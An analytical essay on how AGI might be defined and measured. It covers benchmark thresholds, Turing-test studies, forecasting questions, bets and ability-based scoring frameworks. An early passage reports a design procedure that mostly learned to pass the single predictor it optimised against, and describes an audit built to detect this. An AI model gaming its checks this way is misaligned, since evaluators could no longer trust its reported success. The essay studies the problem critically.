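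The evidence about the present was much weaker. One design procedure optimised its sequences against a single fallible predictor and mostly learned to pass that predictor's test. It solved 43 of the 60 targets according to that predictor, but only one design passed when it also had to succeed under two other predictors. On the same 43 targets, 2 of its designs passed under a predictor it had never used, compared with 26 from a standard solver.

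To detect this, the audit requires the system to commit to its answer before a held-out judge, one that it has not optimised against, evaluates it. The audit then reports six findings separately instead of giving a single verdict. Chen and colleagues applied it to a second procedure of their own, designed to satisfy two predictors at once:

| What the audit examines | Finding |
|---|---|
| Whether the old verifier could have certified a success | Impossible, by proof |
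| Improvement over the old system | Established: from 0 to between 1 and 9 of 60 targets |
| Advantage over a procedure that games one predictor | Established, but narrow |
| Advantage over an undirected search with the same allowance | None found |
| Advantage according to the held-out predictor | Weak |
| Absence of ready-made design software | Established |

The researchers found in an audit of their own work that undirected search did as well as the system. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the system look successful.

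Procedures written by language models did better than the researchers' own. Among targets that both kinds of procedure had apparently solved, the held-out predictor confirmed 29.3 per cent of the designs from two model-written procedures and 9.5 per cent of those from the researchers' procedure. The model-written procedures also queried the predictors far less often, so extra queries could not explain their advantage. The researchers transferred seven features that might explain it to their own procedure, one at a time, but none reproduced the advantage. They decline to call the result a discovery because they reserve that word for cases where someone has identified the mechanism and shown that it works elsewhere.

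That last requirement suits a claim to have found a new principle of RNA design, but it would be too strict for discoveries in general, because a valid proof establishes a theorem even if nobody knows how its author thought of it. The experiment is also limited because its three predictors share assumptions about the physics of folding, two of them often agree, and nobody made the molecules in a laboratory. Six models wrote procedures, but the comparison covers only the two whose code ran without timing out.

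The audit also uses a modest definition of "new". It compares a system with its own earlier state and does not cover what the underlying language model had read. A result could therefore be new by this standard without being H-new, or even P-new to the model.

The comparisons would still be useful in mathematics. Lean's proof checking is very hard to fool, but it can't show whether a proof resulted from greater ability or more computing. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes effort does not include a run in which 10,000 agents based on an earlier model worked on the same problem with the same guidance. If such a run had also succeeded, much of the credit would belong to the number of agents and how people organised them.

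## How were the numerical thresholds chosen?

Even a well-run test or audit needs a number at which the verdict changes. The schematic criterion sets the pass rate at 95 per cent and leaves the number of discoveries blank. No accepted theory supplies either figure. Of the thresholds already published, Turing's was a forecast, ARC Prize (2024) called its own "somewhat arbitrary", and the others came with little or no explanation.

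### Turing's 70 per cent

In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore succeed at least 30 per cent of the time. Turing did not explain the 70 per cent or the five minutes. He had little need to, because he was guessing how far programmers would get by about 2000, not setting a standard for intelligence.

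Turing's test set no numerical threshold. In the original game, a man tries to pass as a woman, and Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's place. In a BBC discussion in 1952, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, so the 70 per cent mark was an early milestone towards passing the test.

Later readers treated the 30 per cent figure as a pass mark. In 2014, the University of Reading held a contest in which a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human. The organisers announced that the chatbot had passed the Turing test because it had fooled more than 30 per cent of the judges.

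Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a more careful version in 2025. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. In some games, the researchers told the model to pose as an introverted young person who used internet slang. They also tested ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| System | Interrogators took it for the human | Interrogators were right |
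|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Turing's forecast has come true, about 25 years late. If the forecast were a pass mark, four of these six entries would pass, and ELIZA would miss by only seven percentage points. Jones and Bergen used a stricter standard, requiring that interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the human. Only the two models with personas met it. Jones and Bergen still did not declare AGI, and they described the test as a measure of how humanlike a system seems, and only indirectly of its intelligence. The large effect of the persona supports this description, since a paragraph of instructions is unlikely to have doubled GPT-4.5's intelligence.

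### ARC Prize's 85 per cent

The 2024 ARC Prize competition offered $600,000 to the first team to score 85 per cent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark of coloured grids. At the launch, the organisers said that people averaged 85 per cent on the public evaluation tasks. They withdrew the claim a day later because the published research had tested people only on the easier training tasks. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* traces the human figure to a 2021 New York University study, in which online workers tried 40 of the training tasks and solved about 84 per cent on average.

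ARC Prize kept the target and gave its reasons. It had considered scores as high as 95 to 100 per cent, but settled on 85 because of the existing literature and because it was high enough to count the benchmark as solved but low enough to allow for flaws in the tasks. Allowing for flaws is sensible, since audits of other benchmarks have found them. However, ARC Prize did not estimate how many of its tasks were flawed, so this reason would have supported 80 or 90 per cent equally well.

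Comparison with people does not settle the choice of 85 per cent either, because one human baseline is well above it and another is well below. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tested the original private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent. A later study from New York University estimated the average online worker's score on the public evaluation tasks at about 64 per cent.

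Nobody won the prize in 2024. The best entry scored 55.5 per cent, and its team was ineligible because it chose not to publish its code. The rules also limited each entry to about $10 of computing, which mattered as much as the 85 per cent threshold. Chollet and colleagues estimated that an existing method, in which a language model writes programs and keeps those that fit the examples, could reach 85 per cent by trying about 100 million programs per task. That would cost millions of dollars. They concluded that a score reflects both a method and its computing budget.

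A preview of OpenAI's o3 passed 85 per cent in December 2024, outside the competition and far above its budget. Chollet responded that passing ARC-AGI did not amount to achieving AGI, and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. ARC Prize had likewise written in June that beating the benchmark was necessary but not sufficient for AGI. It had also expected that a solution would, at a minimum, stop AI from inventing facts and being inconsistent, which make people distrust it. Models now score above 97 per cent on the original benchmark, but users still have to check their output for invented facts and inconsistencies.

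In 2025, the competition moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2 and kept the 85 per cent target. But the average person who tried the new tasks solved about 60 per cent of them, so the target was now far above the human average. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the grand prize remained unclaimed and answered the question of whether AGI had arrived with "Not yet".

It also quoted a different criterion from Chollet that has no numerical threshold. By this criterion, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This avoids an arbitrary percentage, but someone must still decide how long to search for such a task before giving up.

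### Metaculus's two questions

Journalists often report the forecasts on the website Metaculus as predictions of when AGI will arrive. The forecasts come from two questions, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Each lists four conditions that a single system must meet:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
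|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on problems about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average in the multi-subject exam MMLU, and at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admissions test | 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, at the first try |
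| Games or robotics | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car from instructions |

"Single system" has a fairly strict meaning here. The system that sits the SAT must, for example, also be able to explain its reasoning and describe what it is doing in the video game. This rules out a bundle of four specialised programs.

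Some of the thresholds have a clear basis. People score above 90 per cent on the pronoun problems, so a 90 per cent threshold means roughly human performance. About three-quarters of students who take the SAT score below its threshold, the 75th percentile, even though the conditions for weakly general AI are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. The question includes no reason for the 90 per cent threshold on MMLU, though the exam's developers had estimated that experts would score 89.8 per cent.

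The requirement to score 75 per cent in every subject may be impossible to meet honestly. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions it examined. A system that knew all the right answers could therefore lose marks where the answer key is wrong.

The conversation conditions are the least precise. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test) (2023)* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions for weakly general AI, because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. The annual Loebner contest stopped after 2019 and nobody had won the silver prize, so Metaculus would have to decide what counts as equivalent. The question about general AI requires a system to pass its Turing test "reliably", but accepts a single demonstration.

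Both questions were still open in July 2026. According to Metaculus's list of AGI questions, the median forecast for weakly general AI had moved from November 2027 (as of September 2025) to August 2028, and the one for general AI from April 2030 (as of February 2025) to October 2032. The dates moved later even though models were improving quickly. This may be because somebody has to organise a long Turing test and build a robot that can assemble the car, and few people have a reason to do either. If so, the forecasts are partly about whether anyone will run the tests.

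People could still dispute whether a system that met the conditions was AGI. Manifold's prediction market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the worry that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might satisfy all four conditions for general AI. Traders gave a 76 per cent chance that the market's creator would judge the first qualifying system not to be AGI. Only a handful of people had traded, so the percentage means little, but the worry is reasonable.

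### Marcus and Brundage's eight out of ten

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out a bet between Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on a list of ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these odds, Brundage needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance.

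Four of the tasks are ones that ordinary adults might manage:

- following the plot of a new film
- answering questions about a new novel
- writing an accurate short biography or obituary
- learning almost any new video game within hours

Two tasks, writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, are at the level of experts. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

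Marcus and Brundage call success on eight tasks "strong evidence" of generality but do not explain why they chose eight. Six of the tasks are at or below expert level and the other four are above it, so anyone who completes eight must complete at least two of the harder four. A threshold of six would not have required any of those four. Marcus and Brundage may have chosen eight for this reason, but they do not say so.

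It also means that hardly any human could pass. A Pulitzer-winning novelist is unlikely to also make a Nobel-level discovery. Several readers of the bet objected that the list therefore describes something beyond AGI, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes the same complaint. But Marcus and Brundage offered eight out of ten as strong evidence of AGI, not as a necessary condition, so the list can be far harder than AGI requires.

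The last task contains another threshold. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how they had framed it, Marcus and Brundage specified that a system should translate the proofs in 20 papers from different areas and must succeed on all 20. A system that could translate 95 per cent of such papers would fail this test about 64 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. The terms set no required number of successes for most of the other tasks. A reader pointed out in the comments on Marcus and Brundage's post that a single good legal brief could be a fluke.

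Much depends on the judges, who have broad discretion and must be acceptable to both men. Developers may spend up to roughly $1 million on computing and ten weeks of one person's work adapting a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. In September 2026, in remarks reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. That is one party's opinion, and it may be too strict. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are at least relevant to the video-game task, and AI systems have translated some very long proofs into Lean.

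### The 0.95 on a Kardashev-style scale

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, ranks AI systems from level 0, fixed automation, to level 5, superintelligence, with "Full AGI" at level 4. He adapts the scale from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's 1964 ranking of civilisations by how much energy they could use. He scores systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, generality, planning and memory, and sets minimum scores for each level.

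The lowest level requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted workflows. This score measures something different from the 95 per cent in the schematic criterion. To calculate it, Chojecki divides the average number of actions a system takes without interruption by a fixed maximum, then rescales the result. If the maximum is 100 actions, a system that averages 95 uninterrupted actions scores 0.95 before rescaling, regardless of the quality of those actions.

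The threshold for full AGI is lower, at 0.90, but it applies to open-ended work, which is much harder than a scripted workflow such as copying figures from one form to another. Ordinary office software can score 0.95 on this scale if the tasks are easy enough.

Chojecki calls his thresholds defaults, which particular fields may tighten over time, and does not derive them where he sets them out. They also depend on how he rescales the raw scores:

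**score = (raw result − lower anchor) / (upper anchor − lower anchor), limited to between 0 and 1**

The lower anchor might be the score of a well-tuned language model, and the upper anchor the score of a team of experts. Suppose the anchors are 40 and 80 points. A system with 76 points then scores 0.90 and meets the threshold for generality at level 4. If a better model raises the lower anchor to 60, the same system scores 0.80 and misses the threshold. Chojecki therefore requires testers to publish the anchors and keep them fixed for a set period, but the choice of anchors is as much a part of the threshold as the 0.90 is.

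The superintelligence level also uses the figure 0.95, requiring a system to outperform teams of experts by a set margin in at least 95 per cent of task families. The same condition requires that margin in every family, so the 95 per cent requirement is redundant. Chojecki acknowledges this and says he keeps it as a reminder. He illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, which do not show that any real system has reached a particular level. Simple automation, in use for years, presumably meets the lowest level.

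### Pass marks and five-sigma discoveries

Some other fields have better methods for choosing cut-offs. Examiners in medicine and nursing often use the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent, and each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the average of these estimates across all experts and questions. If the panel's average estimates for a four-question test are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the borderline candidate would get 2.8 questions right on average, so the pass mark is 70 per cent.

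An Angoff pass mark takes the difficulty of the questions into account, unlike a round number such as 95 per cent. It still rests on judgement, and another panel might choose a different mark. Gene Glass argued in 1978 that every way of deriving such a standard was either arbitrary or based on arbitrary premises. James Popham replied that a standard can depend on judgement without being capricious. An experienced nurse who sets a pass mark, for example, has worked with barely competent colleagues and seen what they got wrong.

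No panel has this kind of experience with AGI, because people disagree about which system, if any, is a borderline case. The experts could imagine an ordinary adult instead, but a machine that matched the adult's score might lack other abilities that people with that score usually have.

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at five sigma, or five standard deviations. Random variation alone would produce a signal at least that strong about once in 3.5 million experiments. The figure is a convention, but physicists chose a strict one partly because they search so many places for new particles that some impressive flukes are bound to turn up. In December 2015, for example, the two largest experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, both reported an excess of photon pairs that vanished when they collected more data.

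Anyone who tests an AI system against many criteria faces a similar problem, which is a good reason to demand stronger evidence from a company that can choose which result to announce.

Particle physics' five-sigma convention cannot supply a threshold for AGI, because it relies on calculating what detectors should record if there is no new particle, and nobody can calculate what scores a system without general intelligence should obtain. Five sigma also does not protect against faulty equipment. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light, at a significance of six sigma, and later found a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Louis Lyons, a physicist who works on statistics, has argued that the required level should vary with factors such as how surprising the claim is.

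### The cost of errors

A third approach is to ask what happens when an output is wrong. Suppose that someone uses a system's outputs without checking them. A correct output brings a gain of *B*, a wrong one causes a loss of *L*, and the system is right with probability *p*. On average, each output is worth:

**p·B − (1 − p)·L**

If the alternative is to do nothing, using the system pays when this is greater than zero, which means when:

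**p > L / (L + B)**

The required success rate depends only on how large the loss is compared with the gain:

| Loss from a wrong output | Required success rate |
|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| 4 times the gain | 80% |
| 19 times the gain | 95% |
| 99 times the gain | 99% |
| 999 times the gain | 99.9% |

A threshold of 95 per cent is right only when a wrong output does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If a programmer saves ten minutes with each correct suggestion and loses ten with each wrong one, a system that is right 60 per cent of the time is already useful. If a wrong drug dose does a thousand times as much harm as a correct one does good, even 99.9 per cent is slightly too low.

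The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure we need to be before we accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. He contrasted a poisonous ingredient in a drug with a defect in a batch of belt buckles.

The alternative to using a system is often to pay a person. Suppose a person is right 97 per cent of the time and costs $10 per task, while the system costs $1. If a correct output is worth $50 and a wrong one loses $100, the system is the better choice whenever it is right more than 91 per cent of the time. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth $1.50 per task, so the $9 saving makes up for six points. Checking the outputs also changes the threshold. If a check costs $1 and catches every error, the system earns more than it costs once it is right more than 4 per cent of the time, because each output costs $2 and each correct one is worth $50.

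These calculations can justify a threshold for a particular use, because *B* and *L* have definite values there, but general intelligence has no single use. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time on every kind of task is good enough for the programmer and far too dangerous for the pharmacist, yet it would be strange to say that it has general intelligence when the programmer uses it and lacks it when the pharmacist does. Averaging the gains and losses over the whole economy would give a single number, but it would only show whether deploying the system everywhere would be profitable. That number could change with the price of insurance even if the system's abilities stayed the same.

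A defender could instead apply the formula to the declaration itself. Declaring AGI has consequences when a contract or law refers to it, as in the reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to 100 billion dollars in profit. *p* is then the probability that the system is AGI, *B* is the gain from declaring it correctly and *L* is the loss from declaring it falsely. If safeguards would do four times as much good when a system is AGI as harm when it is not, a regulator should require them once *p* exceeds 20 per cent. An investor who would lose nine times as much from a false declaration as she would gain from a true one should wait until *p* exceeds 90 per cent.

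Both thresholds would be justified, and they could apply to the same system at the same time. But the regulator and the investor would need to know what "AGI" meant before they could estimate *p*, so they cannot use their calculations to define the term.

### The case for fixing an arbitrary cut-off

An arbitrary cut-off can still be useful. People don't suddenly become fit to vote at eighteen, but a fixed age is better than letting officials decide who is mature enough, because officials might favour their own supporters. People who argue about AGI also have interests and reputations to protect. If they agree on a threshold before they know the results, it is harder for a company to call whatever it has just built AGI, or for a critic to demand more after every success.

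A fixed cut-off also lets people score forecasts. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. People can compare scores over many questions to see whose judgement deserves trust. Nobody can score a prediction that "AGI" will arrive by 2028 if the forecasters later disagree about whether it did.

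Nobody has justified the threshold of eight tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, but the bet has the advantage that its ten tasks were fixed in advance. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's further prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the ten by the end of 2025. Because the list was already public, he could not replace a task that turned out to be easy.

This is a good argument for having some fixed threshold, but it does not favour any particular one. Seven out of ten would have prevented reinterpretation just as well as eight. Fixing the threshold also does not make meeting it the same as reaching AGI. Forecasters on Metaculus can score very well by predicting when a system will meet the four conditions, yet learn very little about its other abilities.

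Announcing a target also gives developers something to aim at. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, though the prompt had not explained it. This suggested that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training, but ARC Prize could not tell whether this was accidental or deliberate. ARC Prize keeps its scoring tasks private, but believes that models can still overfit when the public and private tasks are too similar. Its targets may therefore have become easier to reach without an equal gain in general ability.

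A criterion needs to fix the version of the test as well as the score. Under the rules of Manifold's prediction market *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, the threshold would stay at 85 per cent even if the organisers changed their requirements. The rules named Chollet's benchmark and its private set but not the version. The threshold stayed the same, but the 2025 competition used ARC-AGI-2, and one trader complained that a switch to a harder set of tasks would be unfair to people who had already put a lot of work into their solutions.

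## Can AGI be defined by comparison with human abilities?

People are the only uncontested example of general intelligence, so comparing a system with them seems less arbitrary than setting a round number as the threshold. If a system can do everything a human mind can do, it is hard to see what else anyone could require. But researchers still have to decide which people to compare it with, which abilities to test and how to combine the results. They have made these decisions differently in three detailed frameworks since 2023.

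### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and concludes that a good one should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. On this view, an AGI needs neither consciousness nor a brain-like design. A system qualifies once it has shown it can do the required tasks, even if legal or safety concerns prevent its deployment. It doesn't need physical skills, but it must be able to learn new tasks and ask for help when needed.

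The framework has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Morris and colleagues placed the systems of the time as follows:

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
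| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, the leading language models were at the "Competent" level for short essays and simple programming but only at the "Emerging" level for mathematics and factual accuracy, so they classified the models as "Emerging AGI". They consider "Competent AGI" the closest match to what most people have meant by "AGI".

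The labels can settle some disputes. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here, they were in effect claiming that the models had reached level 1, and Morris and colleagues agree. OpenAI's definition, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, corresponds to level 4. But the labels can also cause confusion. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Morris and colleagues argued that current systems were competent narrow AI and had not reached any level of genuine AGI, but their table lists ChatGPT under "Emerging AGI". The mistake is understandable, since few people would expect a category with "AGI" in its name to include systems barely better than an unskilled person at most tasks.

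The percentiles are more demanding than they look, because they refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. If one adult in 20 can program, the median programmer is at the 97.5th percentile of all adults. Even Competent AGI, the second level, has to match the median programmer, translator, tax adviser and so on across most cognitive tasks, which requires far more breadth than any one person has.

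Morris and colleagues set fairly precise thresholds for performance but none for generality, because they do not specify how many tasks count as "most". They hesitate to adopt a rule such as 90 per cent of a benchmark and leave the required share as an open research question. They expect it to be very high, but probably below 100 per cent because people's abilities are uneven too. They also did not build the benchmark, but recommend one to which testers keep adding new tasks.

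Generality is also a matter of degree, although the table has only two columns for it. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI agents separately on autonomy, power to affect their surroundings, complexity of goals and generality. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide generality into five levels, whereas Morris and colleagues treat it as binary. If "most" means more than half, a binary scale puts a system competent at 49 per cent of cognitive tasks in the same category as one that can only play chess.

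This objection applies to the table more than to the idea behind it, since a range of tasks can be wider or narrower. Testers could drop the columns and report the share of tasks on which a system reaches at least each level, for example 95 per cent for emerging, 60 per cent for competent and 20 per cent for expert. They would still need a list of tasks.

### Ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

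In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a theory of human intelligence that most major intelligence tests now follow.

CHC theory came out of a statistical method called factor analysis. Psychologists give many people many tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who know many words also tend to know many facts, and people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at other spatial puzzles. Factor analysis explains such patterns by a smaller number of underlying abilities. Raymond Cattell and John Horn distinguished the ability to reason about new problems from acquired knowledge, and later added other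 broad abilities. In 1993, John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data, in which he organised abilities into three layers. Dozens of narrow abilities are at the bottom, a few broad ones are in the middle, and a single general factor, *g*, is at the top. This factor reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the combined theory, adapted it into ten abilities worth 10 points each. A system with all 100 points is an AGI. They published scores for two models in October 2025:

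| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Update a short list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
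| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film seen last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

This profile is jagged, with very strong abilities beside very weak ones. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but none in long-term memory storage, because it does not learn from its conversations after training ends. Hendrycks and colleagues add that strong abilities can hide weak ones, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a developer can paste a whole project into a model's context window, the text it can consider at once, so that the model seems to remember the project. The researchers think this takes a lot of computation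 and is unworkable for tasks that build up context over weeks. A search engine can similarly make up for a model's unreliable recall of facts.

The framework describes tasks rather than setting a fixed test, and graders use the best evaluations available to decide whether a system can do them. This makes it harder to train a model just to score well, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders might arrive at different totals. The score of 57 therefore depends partly on the graders' judgement.

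The score is also old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and nobody appears to have published a score on these ten abilities for GPT-6 Astra or any other 2026 model. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (October 2025) reviewed each of GPT-5's gaps and judged that ordinary research and engineering could probably close all of them except memory storage, which would need a breakthrough. Adam Khoja, who also co-authored Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

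### Aggregating a jagged profile

GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is an arithmetic mean, so a surplus in one ability can make up for a deficit in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a mind does not work like this. He argues that reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on durable storage, so that one very weak ability can hold back the whole system. He suggests replacing the arithmetic mean with a family of means:

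**AGIₚ = ( (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 )^(1/p)**

Here *s₁* to *s₁₀* are the ten scores as percentages, and lowering *p* reduces how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores. When *p* = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

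The table below applies these rules to GPT-5 and two hypothetical systems. One is GPT-5 with its memory storage score raised from 0 to 30 per cent, which Fourati also considers. The other has nine perfect scores and one zero.

| Rule | GPT-5 (October 2025) | GPT-5 with 30% in memory storage | Nine perfect scores, one zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 60% | 90% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
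| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% | 0% |

GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI by the arithmetic mean of its scores, but its geometric mean is zero. Adding a modest long-term memory would raise the arithmetic mean by three points and the geometric mean by 54.

Fourati calculates GPT-5's geometric mean as 16 per cent, not zero, because he replaces any score of zero with a tiny positive number so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. (He also starts from a total of 58 instead of 57, but this makes little difference.) With the published scores, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives about 15 per cent. A thousandth gives 31 per cent and a billionth gives 8 per cent, and no test of GPT-5's memory could show which of these figures is right.

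Fourati prefers to average the formula's results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4. This average depends much less on the tiny number, but it depends on the range of *p*. Averaging from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45 per cent. Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24 per cent is close to its results of 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles. This is weak support, because the two scales have different tasks and different zero points, and nobody has shown that they should agree.

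He also applied the method to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but used 17 ordinary benchmarks instead of the ten abilities, so those results cannot be compared with the 57 per cent.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the main objection. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent but no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile, not just the total. They also have a good defence that they do not spell out. They equate AGI with 100 per cent, and under every rule in the table except the median, a system can reach 100 per cent only if all ten scores are perfect. The arithmetic mean is still fairly strict slightly below that, because a system with a total above 95 per cent has lost fewer than five points altogether and must therefore have more than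 half marks in every ability. Leaving the median aside, the choice of rule hardly affects whether a system counts as AGI, but it greatly affects how far from AGI a system with uneven scores seems to be.

It is also unclear whether one very low score rules out general intelligence. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and Molaison could form almost no new conscious long-term memories for the rest of his life. Two years later, he scored above average on an intelligence test. He needed other people to look after him, which fits the engine comparison, but a rule that gave him a score near zero would measure independence more than intelligence.

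Another weakness of strict rules is that their results depend on how finely the abilities are divided. When Fourati recalculated GPT-5's reasoning score as the unweighted geometric mean of its five components, the score fell from 70 per cent to 5 per cent because GPT-5 had scored zero on one component, adapting to an unstated rule. If psychologists divided human abilities finely enough, most people would probably score zero on at least one too.

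The arithmetic mean depends in a different way on how abilities are divided. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. If Hendrycks and colleagues had counted these three as one ability and weighted the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 47 per cent. If they had kept all ten but doubled the weight of memory storage to 20 per cent, it would have scored 51 per cent. They acknowledge that equal weighting, which they chose to reward breadth, is one of many reasonable options.

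*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an alternative to averaging, in which a system's worst result within each family of abilities must clear that family's own threshold. GPT-5 would fail any such rule with a threshold above zero for memory storage. However, requiring many separate passes makes measurement error more serious, since a system with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60 per cent chance of passing them all.

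### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues avoid the choice of an average by not calculating one across faculties. Their 2026 framework has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which is the production of text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

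Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Knowledge is only part of memory here, and mathematics has no category of its own, so the areas where language models are strongest carry less weight than in the 2025 framework. Learning, attention and metacognition are more prominent.

To evaluate a system, testers first give it a wide range of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should be secret, to prevent contamination, and independent auditors should check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each of the ten faculties and present the results as a profile.

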